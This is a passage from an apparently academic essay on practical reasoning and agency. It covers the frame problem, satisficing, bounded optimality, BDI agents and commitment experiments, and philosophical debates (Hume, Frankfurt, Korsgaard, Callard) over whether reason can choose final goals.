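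Allen and Bekoff also denied that beliefs have to show up in practical reasoning. A predator's mental image of its prey or a bee's map of its surroundings might be a genuine representation even if the resulting behaviour fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then tell such states from ones that represent nothing. Evolution makes most behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, whether or not the animal understands what it is doing, so researchers have to test it in unusual ones. This is sound advice for collecting evidence, but failing to find a way to make an animal act on a belief doesn't show that it has none. Heyes and Dickinson themselves urge caution before concluding that an action isn't intentional.

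The tests also don't establish that an animal compares options. A rat that stops pressing for bad pellets has taken account of one action's outcome, but it may not have compared that action with another. Even when there is also a chain to pull, the rat might judge separately whether each action is worth doing. Dolan and Dayan report more direct evidence of comparison. Rats in a maze often hesitate where the path divides and look back and forth, and those that do this more learn better. At these points, cells in the hippocampus that normally respond to the rat's location become active in a way that fits an internal exploration of the paths ahead. Rats with hippocampal damage don't look back and forth, and healthy rats do so less as they get to know the maze. These findings don't prove that rats weigh one predicted result against another, but they are what we would expect if rats did.

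## Narrowing the options and committing to a plan

An experimenter who gives a rat a lever and a chain has already cut its options down to two. Calculations of expected utility also start from a list of options. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that decision theorists take this list as given, which assumes that somebody has already worked out what the agent could do to reach its ends. The lecturer compared walking with taking the bus. She could also have cycled, called a taxi, asked a neighbour for a lift or given the lecture by video, and she could have left at any minute of the morning. She could not have compared all these combinations before the lecture began.

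An agent with limited time has to ignore most of its options without examining each one first, because examining them all to reject the bad ones would take as long as comparing them.

### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrow version of this difficulty when they used logic to describe actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a red object in a house. A programmer writes one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, it should end up blue. But a computer can't deduce this from the two rules, because neither excludes a change of colour during the move. The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so 100 actions and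 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. Logicians have since found workable ways to express the general assumption that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they changed, so this technical problem is more or less solved.

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it must update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if the cup has one in it. It needn't reconsider the room temperature or the date. A simple robot can check every fact it has stored each time it acts, but a robot that knew as much as a person could not. Many programs therefore update only the facts that bear directly on the current goal, but a tea-making robot that worked this way would lose track of the spoon.

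Dennett illustrated the problem with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come too. The second robot works out the side effects of its actions, and its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

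What is relevant to an action depends on the task, so a single list for each action would not be enough. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A designer could write a separate list for each kind of situation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot would then have to recognize which situation it was in, and to do that it would need to know which features were relevant.

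The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast access to information doesn't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the difficulty is in realizing that bananas and mandolins matter to the task.

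People don't solve the problem perfectly either. Beginners at chess regularly miss consequences that they have all the information to work out. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how an agent should decide what to leave out. Müller thinks Fodor asks too much, because Fodor calls it irrational to attend to less than all the relevant and available evidence, and no agent could attend to all of it. Müller is right that leaving out evidence needn't be irrational, but some ways of doing it are much better than others, and how an agent comes to have a good one still needs explaining, as Fodor says.

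The problem is most acute for a system that stores its knowledge as separate sentences and has to search through them. Murray Shanahan, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, and Bernard Baars have proposed that the brain instead runs many specialized processes at once. Each determines whether its own information is relevant, and the relevant contributions come together in a shared workspace, so no process has to go through the irrelevant facts one by one. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions of the problem only superficially related to the original. Even if that is right, an agent that wants to compare options still needs a way to narrow them to a short list.

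### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, proposed that people deal with limited time by satisficing. They set a standard for what is good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it, so they don't need to list every option or rank the ones they have seen.

Suppose the lecturer is looking for a flat. Flats are worth between 0 and 10 to her, with every value equally likely, and each viewing costs her the equivalent of 0.2 points in time and trouble. If the best flat so far is worth *a*, the next one is better with probability (10 − *a*)/10, and when it is better, it is better by (10 − *a*)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more viewing is therefore

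$$\frac{10-a}{10} \times \frac{10-a}{2} = \frac{(10-a)^2}{20}$$

This equals the cost of 0.2 when *a* is 8, so she should take the first flat worth at least 8. On average she will view five flats and get one worth 9, which leaves 8 after she subtracts the cost of looking. If she viewed fifty flats and took the best, she could expect one worth 9.8, but the viewings would cost 10, so she would do better to take a flat at random without looking. If each viewing cost 0.8 instead, she should take the first flat worth at least 6.

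In this example, satisficing is a way of maximizing expected utility when the time spent searching is counted. But the calculation requires the range of values and their probabilities, which someone new to a town doesn't know. Finding them out would take time, and so would deciding how much time to spend on it. Simon's agents avoid this by adjusting their standard as they search, raising it if good options turn up easily and lowering it if nothing meets it. This may not give the best possible standard, but it takes hardly any thought.

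### The best action and the best program

Russell's bounded optimality applies to the program that produces an agent's actions. Let *M* be a machine, *L_M* the set of programs that can run on it, and Agent(*l*, *M*) the policy that results from running program *l* on *M*. The best program is

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E}, U)$$

where V, **E** and *U* mean the same as in the formula for perfect rationality. The difference is that this formula picks only among policies that some program can produce on the machine in the time available.

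A program that is best in this sense can still choose a worse action than another program would. Suppose a chess computer has one minute per move. In that time, program A finds the best move in 90 of 100 positions, and no other program that fits on the machine finds more. Program B finds it in 80, including one position that A gets wrong. If programs are scored by the number of best moves they find, A is bounded optimal despite that mistake, because any change that corrected it would make A miss at least one best move that it now finds. A single bad move is therefore poor evidence that an agent is badly designed.

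Judging whole programs also means that a program needn't work out how long to think, because its designers, or evolution in the case of an animal, may have built in a good rule for when to stop. But someone still has to find that program, and a slightly faster chip could make a different one the best. Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard for hard problems. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine, however hard the problems become.

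Bounded optimality still defines intelligence by success, so it doesn't require a program to compare options. The best program for a small machine in a stable world might never compare them, though one for a larger machine in a changing world might do so often.

### Intentions

An agent can also narrow its options by relying on earlier decisions. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are a third kind of mental state beside beliefs and desires, and that neither of the other two can replace them. The lecturer may want to teach at ten and also want to stay in bed all morning. She can want both without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both. She may also believe that she will be late without intending to be. Unlike a desire or a belief, an intention settles what to do. Once she intends to teach at ten, she stops considering whether to go and starts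 working out how to get there.

Bratman and colleagues describe three ways this saves thought. The intention gives her a definite problem to solve: how to reach campus by ten. It rules out options that conflict with it, such as a dentist's appointment at half past nine. It also gives her something to rely on in other decisions, so she can arrange to meet a student after the lecture.

Intentions can do this only if they are fairly stable. Someone who reopened every decision whenever a new thought occurred to them would save no time. Plans should also be partial, because people can't foresee the details and often needn't settle them early. For example, someone may plan to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. They can also plan to spend all their cash at lunch, since they can pay for the book by card. The two plans conflict only if they also intend to pay for the book in cash.

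In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose for artificial agents, one process generates means to ends that the agent already intends, and another generates options in response to changes in the world. A filter then removes any options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent fully compares only those that remain. The filter has to take much less computation than the comparison, or it would save nothing. For instance, it could check only whether two activities overlap in time, even if that let through a few options that conflict in some other way.

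Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from an engineer's point of view. Under classical decision theory, an agent should recalculate the best action after every change in its surroundings, but the world may change again while it calculates. An ordinary computer program runs to the end once started, even if its task has become pointless. To avoid both extremes, a system has to remember what it last decided, as well as what it believes and wants. Rao and Georgeff call this stored decision the system's intentions.

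### When to drop a goal

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal account of how firmly an agent holds to a goal. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, they specify the agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop the goal. Their central definition is that of a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ if

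$$\begin{aligned}&\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ \varphi)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x, \neg\varphi)\ \wedge\\ &\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\varphi) \vee \text{BEL}(x, \Box\neg\varphi),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ \varphi)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that the agent has chosen for φ to come true later and believes that it isn't true yet. The symbol □ means "always", so the second line means that before the agent gives up the goal, it must come to believe either that φ is true or that it never will be. If being on campus is a persistent goal for the lecturer, she doesn't give it up until she thinks she has arrived or never will.

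Cohen and Levesque define an intention to perform an action as a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If the lecturer intends to send an email this evening but hits the send button with her elbow this morning, she hasn't carried out her intention, because she didn't believe she was about to send it.

The definition also helps distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. *Cohen and Levesque*, a summary of their theory, lists several properties of intention, including that agents tend to try again after failing and that they need not intend the side effects they foresee. The lecturer who walks in the rain expects her shoes to get wet but doesn't intend it, so if they stay dry, she won't go out again to wet them.

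Giving up a goal only when it is achieved or impossible can be foolish. If the lecture is cancelled, the agent can still get to campus but has no reason to go. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, an earlier paper by Rao and Georgeff, calls agents that follow this rule "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativized commitment, which the agent may drop when some further condition holds, such as the lecture being cancelled. Most instrumental goals seem to need a condition like this, because they are worth pursuing only while the goal they serve is worth pursuing.

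The computer scientist Munindar Singh found more surprising problems, which Creel and colleagues describe and try to fix. The theory assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever. Suppose someone has the persistent goal that it will snow in Cairo, never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is never wrong when they believe it has happened. They must eventually drop the goal, and they can do so only once they believe it has snowed. Since they are never wrong about this, the theory implies that it will snow in Cairo even if they do nothing. To prevent this, Creel and colleagues also assume that agents don't put off acting forever, so a committed agent must at some point form a plan it expects to work.

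Singh also noticed that an agent can't intend to perform the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be one the agent believes it hasn't yet achieved, and it has just performed the action. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action for the sake of a result. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. This correction is useful because it connects the action to an outcome the agent can check, much as a rat that evaluates connects pressing a lever to food.

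### The belief-desire-intention loop

Rao and Georgeff turned these ideas into a program that runs in a loop. They also helped to build OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft, and other agents that modelled the wind or decided the order of landing. For example, an aircraft might be due to land at 19:00, but after the wind changes, its agent predicts 19:02.

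| Step of the loop | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Reads the list of recent events and produces possible responses | Fly faster or take a shorter path |
| Deliberate | Selects which options to adopt | Fly faster |
| Update intentions | Adds the selected options to the current intentions | Store "fly faster" |
| Execute | Carries out an intended action that is due now | Issue the new speed |
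| Get new events | Adds whatever has happened outside to the list | Radar gives a new position |
| Drop successful attitudes | Removes desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled | If the aircraft is back on schedule, remove "fly faster" |
| Drop impossible attitudes | Removes desires and intentions that the agent can no longer fulfil | If 19:00 is now out of reach, remove it as a target |

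The loop then starts again. Its last two steps match the two ways Cohen and Levesque's agent may give up a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops intentions accordingly, and an open-minded agent lets its desires change as well. They don't think any one of these suits every purpose.

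The agent that decided the landing order in OASIS was single-minded. It stuck to a sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or that the next one could no longer land at its assigned time. Classical decision theory would have required it to recalculate the whole sequence after every change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

Rao and Georgeff admit that the ideal version of the loop can't run, because it requires the agent to derive everything that follows from its beliefs. The practical version stores only simple facts about the present and draws its options from a library of ready-made plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it and the conditions that must hold before the agent can use it. In OASIS, an aircraft could arrive on time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the library contained only the paths that used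 the least fuel.

This avoids the frame problem instead of solving it. The people who wrote the plans had already decided which events and options were relevant to landing aircraft, and the system didn't have to handle anything else. Calling a component "belief" also proves little here, because Rao and Georgeff allow that component to be a single variable, which even a thermostat has.

### Bold and cautious agents

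An agent that filters out options that conflict with its plan will sometimes miss a good one. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, which lets certain kinds of conflicting option through. They call an agent cautious when such an option makes it reconsider and bold when it carries on regardless. They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computers. Rosie has been sent to fix a dead screen, and arrives with a replacement picture tube and a plan to install it.

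| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and keeps to the plan | No, the thinking changes nothing |
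| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No, a moment's thought would have helped |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important jobs | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case Rosie is right to install the worse tube, because the better one wasn't worth the time needed to compare them. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so leads to a worthwhile change. But an agent that could always tell when it would wouldn't need to reconsider, since it could simply switch to the new option. Real agents need a rough rule. Suppose Rosie takes ten minutes to compare repair with replacement, and one time in five this leads to a change that saves half an hour. Reconsidering then takes ten minutes and saves six on average, so Rosie should be bold. If tubes became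 so expensive that the change was worth two hours, Rosie should be cautious.

Researchers used a simulated world called the Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), to test how much commitment to a plan helps. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and fills holes with tiles to earn points. Holes and other objects appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving, at a rate the experimenter sets.

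Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points that an agent collected. Bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

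In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where agents also needed fuel and scored more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate, but not by a huge margin, and the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. The advantage of commitment first grew as the world sped up and then shrank. Filtering saves little when the world changes slowly, because the agent has time to consider everything. As the world speeds up, the time saved matters more, but so does each opportunity the agent misses.

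Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack didn't find a rate of environmental change at which cautious agents did better, perhaps because the most committed agent in Pollack's experiment occasionally reconsidered before finishing a plan and so could avoid the worst results of boldness. The time spent thinking could also explain the difference, since constant reconsideration does no harm if it takes no time. Both experiments support the claim that commitment can make a limited agent more successful, but neither supports a fixed level of commitment.

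They also leave out the hardest part of the problem. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent can instantly recognize potentially significant changes, and reconsider only then. This is easy in the Tileworld, because only a few kinds of thing can matter. A person on the way to work may have to recognize that a smell of gas, a remark by a neighbour or an unusually quiet street is a reason to change plans. An agent that can't recognize such reasons with little computation will be too bold or too cautious however its designers set the override.

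### Does an agent need intentions?

In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock describes the ability to make and execute plans as the essence of a rational agent, and treats knowledge of the world as serving that ability. If he is right, being an agent might also require committing to plans, in addition to having beliefs and evaluating options.

The arguments for intentions mostly support a weaker claim, because they depend on the fact that thinking takes time. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, could compare all its options afresh at every step and would lose nothing by having no intentions. It would be odd to deny for this reason that AIXI is an agent or that its actions are intelligent. An agent that compares a few options, acts at once and starts again also meets the three conditions of Adlam and colleagues without ever committing itself. Commitment therefore seems to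 be a way of using limited resources well, and it already counts towards intelligence under a definition that takes account of efficiency, as Yudkowsky's does.

Even an agent that thinks quickly may have a reason to commit to a plan, because other agents need to know what to expect. If the landing order at an airport changed with every gust of wind, pilots couldn't prepare for it, even if a computer worked out each new order instantly. But commitment is still useful here because it helps in reaching goals, and an agent that modelled the pilots well enough could take their need for predictability into account when comparing its options.

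Commitment is more than a habit, even in limited agents. Commitments and habits both save thought, and both can make an agent persist with an action that no longer looks best. But an agent gives up an intention when it believes it can't succeed, whereas the pigeon that pecked at a light kept pecking even though every peck cancelled its food. An intention that never changed with the agent's beliefs would be hard to tell from a habit, and Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent comes close to having such intentions.

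The belief-desire-intention loop has steps for dropping goals that the agent has achieved or can't achieve, but none for considering whether a goal that is still achievable is worth pursuing. An open-minded agent will drop an intention if its desires change, but the loop doesn't specify what should change them.

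## Whether reason can choose final goals

Hunger, boredom and advertising can change what an agent wants, but philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can change an agent's final goals. They agree that people reason about instrumental goals. For example, a lecturer stops wanting to catch the bus when she learns that it isn't running. If reasoning can't show that one final goal is better than another, nobody can choose final goals well or badly, and it would be odd to count choosing them as part of intelligence.

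### Hume's view

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, called reason "the slave of the passions" and argued that reasoning directs people's desires but never produces them. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without that desire the total would not move him. Reasoning from experience likewise shows what causes what, so someone who wants to avoid pain learns to avoid the things that cause it. But knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both. Hume inferred that reasoning can't oppose a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could hold a desire back.

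Hume also argued that desires can't be mistaken. A belief is false if it doesn't match what it represents, but Hume thought a passion represents nothing. A desire is therefore unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or which means will work. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious loses the longing once they learn that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, the mistake is in the judgement, not the desire. On this view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched needn't have made any mistake.

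Hume's claim that passions represent nothing seems too strong, since people are usually angry with someone about something. But he needs only the weaker claim that a mismatch between a desire and the world doesn't show that anything is wrong with the desire. Desires are like the shopping list in an example Elizabeth Anscombe later gave. If the list doesn't match what is in the basket, the shopper should change the basket. But if a detective is following the shopper to list what goes into the basket, and that list doesn't match, the detective should correct the list.

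People often feel that their reason is fighting their desires. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning.

### The regress

Hume supports his view in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* by imagining a series of questions. If we ask a man why he exercises, he says he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants that, he says sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Avoiding pain is one of his final goals, and a series of explanations can't go on forever.

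The same difficulty arises for anyone who tries to choose between final goals. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend the next ten years writing novels or restoring a wood. To judge one better, she needs a standard, such as how much lasting good each would do. If she already cares about lasting good, this looks like a further goal, and she has only worked out which project serves it better. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why the result should move her. She can ask whether lasting good is worth caring about, but answering that requires another standard.

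The regress doesn't prove Hume's view by itself, because justifying beliefs leads to a regress too. Every reason for a belief is another belief or an experience, and one can always ask why that should be trusted. Few people conclude from this that all beliefs are equally reasonable. Hume's case therefore depends on there being some standard that applies to beliefs but not to final goals.

Many people find the consequences of Hume's view hard to accept. Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that if rationality is just maximizing utility, someone who spends every evening howling efficiently at the moon counts as rational by default. A follower of Hume can reply that the howler probably also wants sleep and friends, and is pursuing them badly. But if the howler wants nothing else, the follower of Hume has no criticism left. In discussions of AI, the orthogonality thesis extends this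 view to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

### Making a vague goal specific

The philosophers Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson held that people can deliberate about ends because many ends are vague, and the agent has to work out what achieving them would consist of. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* adapts an example from Richardson. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and realizes that it would be very nice. Eating the salad *is* eating something light and vegetarian, not a means to it in the way that taking a taxi is a means to getting to the restaurant. She now wants to eat the salad for its own sake, so her reasoning has given her a more specific final goal.

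Kolnai thought that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A physician looking for a suitable treatment remembers facts, consults textbooks and compares probabilities. A consultant with no responsibility for the decision could do all of this just as well, so Kolnai regarded it as theoretical reasoning. The case is different if a dying patient could have either two months in hospital or one month at home. The physician wants what is best for the patient, but medical facts alone can't determine which option is best.

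This kind of reasoning can bring back the regress. If the menu also has a light vegetable soup, the diner's original goal doesn't favour either dish. If she picks the salad because she likes crunchy food, she has relied on another desire she already had. Richardson answers that a good specification makes a person's goals fit together better. For example, the month at home might also let the patient see more of his grandchildren and finish a letter. Goals can then support each other, much as beliefs do, and nobody needs a still higher standard.

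Specification avoids the regress for goals that develop from other goals, but it needs some goals to start with. A person who began with only cruel goals could make them specific and perfectly coherent without finding a reason to give them up.

### Looking for a final goal

David Schmidtz argued in *Choosing Ends* (1994) that a person can have the goal of acquiring a final goal. He called such goals "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career considers medicine, law and music, and chooses medicine. Her choice is a means to settling on a career. Once she has chosen, that goal is achieved, and she treats patients because she cares about medicine.

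This is not a contradiction, because adopting a goal is a different act from pursuing it. The student can have an instrumental reason for adopting medicine as a goal and then pursue it for its own sake. She can also choose well or badly. If she wants work that will absorb her for forty years, medicine is probably a better choice than memorizing bus timetables. She can't start to care about medicine just by deciding to, but she can work in a hospital for a summer and see whether she comes to care about it.

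Schmidtz's argument only moves the regress back a step. The student chose a career by asking which would be absorbing, so she already wanted absorbing work, and the argument doesn't show that reasoning gave her that desire. One could reply that her goals eventually support each other, though this again appeals to coherence. She first looked for something to live for because she wanted to live, and now she wants to live partly because of her patients.

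Still, the argument refutes the common assumption that an agent capable only of instrumental reasoning is stuck with the final goals it started with. Such an agent can acquire new final goals if doing so best serves a goal it already has. Hume could accept this, because in his account the original desire still motivates the change.

### Endorsing one's own desires

People also have desires about their desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants to take a drug and wants to stay off it. He wants the second desire to determine what he does, and if he takes the drug anyway, he feels that he has acted against his own will. Another addict may have the same conflict but not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called this addict a "wanton", and thought that having preferences about one's own will is essential to being a person.

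An agent can have some control over its goals by identifying which of its desires it wants to act on and trying to weaken the others. For example, a person addicted to a drug might avoid the places where they used to buy it. A system that simply acted on its strongest desire couldn't do this.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that desires about desires are still only desires. If merely having a craving doesn't give it authority, the same is true of the addict's wish not to be moved by it. He could also want to have this wish, but the same question would arise about that third desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit decisively to a desire, which makes further questions about higher desires pointless. He later described this commitment as being satisfied with one's desires and having no interest in changing them.

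That may be a good account of which desires are truly a person's own. But as an account of choosing goals by reasoning, it only moves the regress to higher desires, where it ends when the person stops questioning them. A fanatic can be completely satisfied with a terrible goal. Hume might say that the addict's higher desire is just one of the calm passions that people mistake for reason.

### Does taking the means already commit one to a goal's worth?

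Christine Korsgaard argues that Hume's opponents have conceded too much by accepting instrumental reasoning as unproblematic. Suppose a man intends to have injections that will save his life, but stays at home because he is afraid of needles. If his goal is just whatever he wants most at the time, his goal is now to avoid needles, and staying at home achieves that. On this account, nobody could ever fail to take the means to their goals, because every apparent failure would be a change of goal. We can say the man has gone wrong only if we think of him as still committed to the treatment while his fear is stronger. According to Korsgaard, he can be committed to it in this way only if he regards it as worth having.

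*Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler 2024) explains Korsgaard's wider theory, which holds that being an agent commits one to taking the means to one's ends and also to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the principle that one should act only in ways that could be a law for everyone. This would give agents a test for their goals. A plan to get rich by making false promises fails it, because if everybody did this, nobody would believe promises. If Korsgaard is right, the regress ends at a principle that every agent already accepts by acting.

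The usual example against inferring a goal's worth from the requirement to take the means to it comes from Stephen Darwall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) presents a version of it. Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but it doesn't follow that Jo has any reason to pick up a cleaver. If it did, people could give themselves reasons for murder simply by deciding on it. Jo can restore coherence just as well by dropping the plan. The example shows that regarding a goal as worth pursuing doesn't make it so, though it doesn't show that Jo can intend the murder without regarding it as worth committing. Korsgaard therefore needs the categorical imperative to distinguish good goals from bad ones.

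David Enoch has questioned whether anyone needs to accept these commitments. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but isn't committed to the principles that are supposed to define agency. A chess player who doesn't care about winning can stop playing, and Enoch asks why someone couldn't stop being an agent in the same way. Korsgaard's defenders reply that agency is different from chess, because deciding to stop being an agent would itself be an exercise of agency. Leffler answers that a shmagent might never have been an agent. It could plan and act in very sophisticated ways without ever having made the commitments, so it wouldn't have to give them up.

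Korsgaard's reply would escape the regress if all agents had both commitments. Her argument about the man and the injections gives some support to the weaker claim that agents have to keep their goals despite passing desires. But Bratman's intentions can also explain this stability, without requiring agents to judge their goals worthwhile. The step to a principle that rejects some final goals is much harder to defend.

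### Working towards values one doesn't yet hold

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who try to acquire values they don't yet have. For example, a student enrols in a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. Symphonies still bore her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through one. She wouldn't need the class if she already saw everything valuable in the music, but if she saw nothing in it, her only reason to take the class would be the credit.

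Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning anticipatory. The student acts partly for a reason she fully understands, such as the chocolate, and partly for the value of the music, which she understands only dimly. She knows that her reason is incomplete and expects to understand it better later. She differs from Schmidtz's student, who can judge careers by what she already wants, and from an ambitious person who wants to be rich and fully understands what is good about it.

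In the regress, an old goal has to justify a new one. If the new goal follows from the old one, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, adopting it seems arbitrary. Callard reverses this order and thinks the value the student is working towards justifies her effort. Ten years later, when the student loves music, she can see why the effort was worth making, which she was already trying, clumsily, to see when she started.

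This escapes the regress if the music is really worth loving. But a recruit to a cruel cult could also begin with a dim sense of something admirable and end up fully convinced that the effort was worthwhile. Later approval therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. To do that, one has to say that music has value to discover and the cult has none, which Hume would not accept as a discovery of reason. Callard's account still describes better than Hume's how people often come to care about something, because it explains why the student treats her boredom as a failure to hear what is there and not as a reliable judgment of the music.

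### Does rational action always maximize something?

All these replies are about where final goals come from. Other critics object to the idea that acting rationally means bringing about the best results, whatever the goals are.

Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, considers someone choosing among three actions with known results, where the action whose result they like best is stealing. For example, they could get home soonest on somebody else's bicycle, a little later by bus, and very late on foot. They take the bus because they don't steal. They have clear preferences about when to get home and about what to do, but the two rankings differ. A theory that identifies each action with its results can't allow for this difference, so it implies that following the rule against stealing is irrational. Nida-Rümelin finds this unacceptable.

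The alternative is a theory of structural rationality, in which people have reason to do what fits into patterns of action that make sense to them. For example, an examiner who marks a friend's essay by the same scheme as everyone else's is acting as examiners do. Nida-Rümelin argues that actions based on social roles, like this one, aren't irrational merely because nobody can find a quantity that the person is maximizing. Other philosophers use "structural rationality" to mean coherence among a person's attitudes.

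Decision theorists can reply that a utility function doesn't have to measure pleasure, money or time saved. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if utility meant the agent's own welfare, someone who gave up comfort to help others would violate the basic rule of maximizing expected utility. But this person may be combining beliefs and goals well, so anyone who disapproves should object to the goals.

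Utility can therefore also depend on how the agent achieves a result. Suppose getting home early by bicycle is worth 10 to the traveller, taking the bus 8 and walking 2, and stealing the bicycle subtracts 5. The bicycle then scores 5, so the traveller maximizes utility by taking the bus. If the bicycle were the only way to avoid starving, and starving were worth −100, stealing it would score much higher than starving. This fits Nida-Rümelin's concession that stealing might be justified in such a case.

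The economist Amartya Sen described a case that seems harder to represent. A polite guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. No ranking of slices by size explains both choices, because adding a slice she doesn't take makes her switch from small to medium. But one can treat "taking a medium slice when it is the largest" and "taking a medium slice when there is a larger one" as different outcomes. The guest then has a consistent ranking.

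Nida-Rümelin largely accepts this reply. A person who follows moral rules can still maximize what Nida-Rümelin calls subjective value, as long as that value represents all the person's preferences between actions and not just the value of the consequences. On this interpretation, decision theory requires preferences to be coherent. It rules out preferring the bus to the bicycle, the bicycle to walking and walking to the bus, because no set of numbers can represent those preferences.

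If outcomes can include anything about the action, as this reply allows, almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that someone maximizes utility tells us little about why they act. One traveller does not take the bicycle because it belongs to somebody else, and another because a policeman is watching, yet the same utilities could represent both decisions. The travellers would choose differently if the policeman left, so looking at more of their choices would help to distinguish them, but the utilities would still only summarize what their reasons favour. Nida-Rümelin is therefore right that the reasons explain the choice, though acting on reasons is compatible with maximizing, as decision theorists hold.

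### Acting for the sake of a value

Sylvan denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, not a means to building it. Buying the blocks and clearing a space aren't means either, since they only put the builder in a position to begin. Sylvan thinks most of the steps people call means are parts or preconditions like these.

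Sylvan also considers treating one's own actions purely as means a form of alienation. A factory worker who sees no value in the job and does it only for the wage has to manipulate himself into doing it. Someone who ate each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing the sandwich would hardly enjoy it. Sylvan concludes that taking the means to one's ends can't be a genuine requirement of rationality, because such requirements shouldn't recommend this attitude.

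Sylvan proposes that people act for the sake of values, in place of the idea that they take means to ends. Someone who values equality and liberty might, for the sake of both, intend to treat other people as democratic equals. Letting a colleague speak at a meeting is then part of treating people this way. Such smaller actions get their meaning from the values, and the person doesn't have to regard equality as a quantity to maximize.

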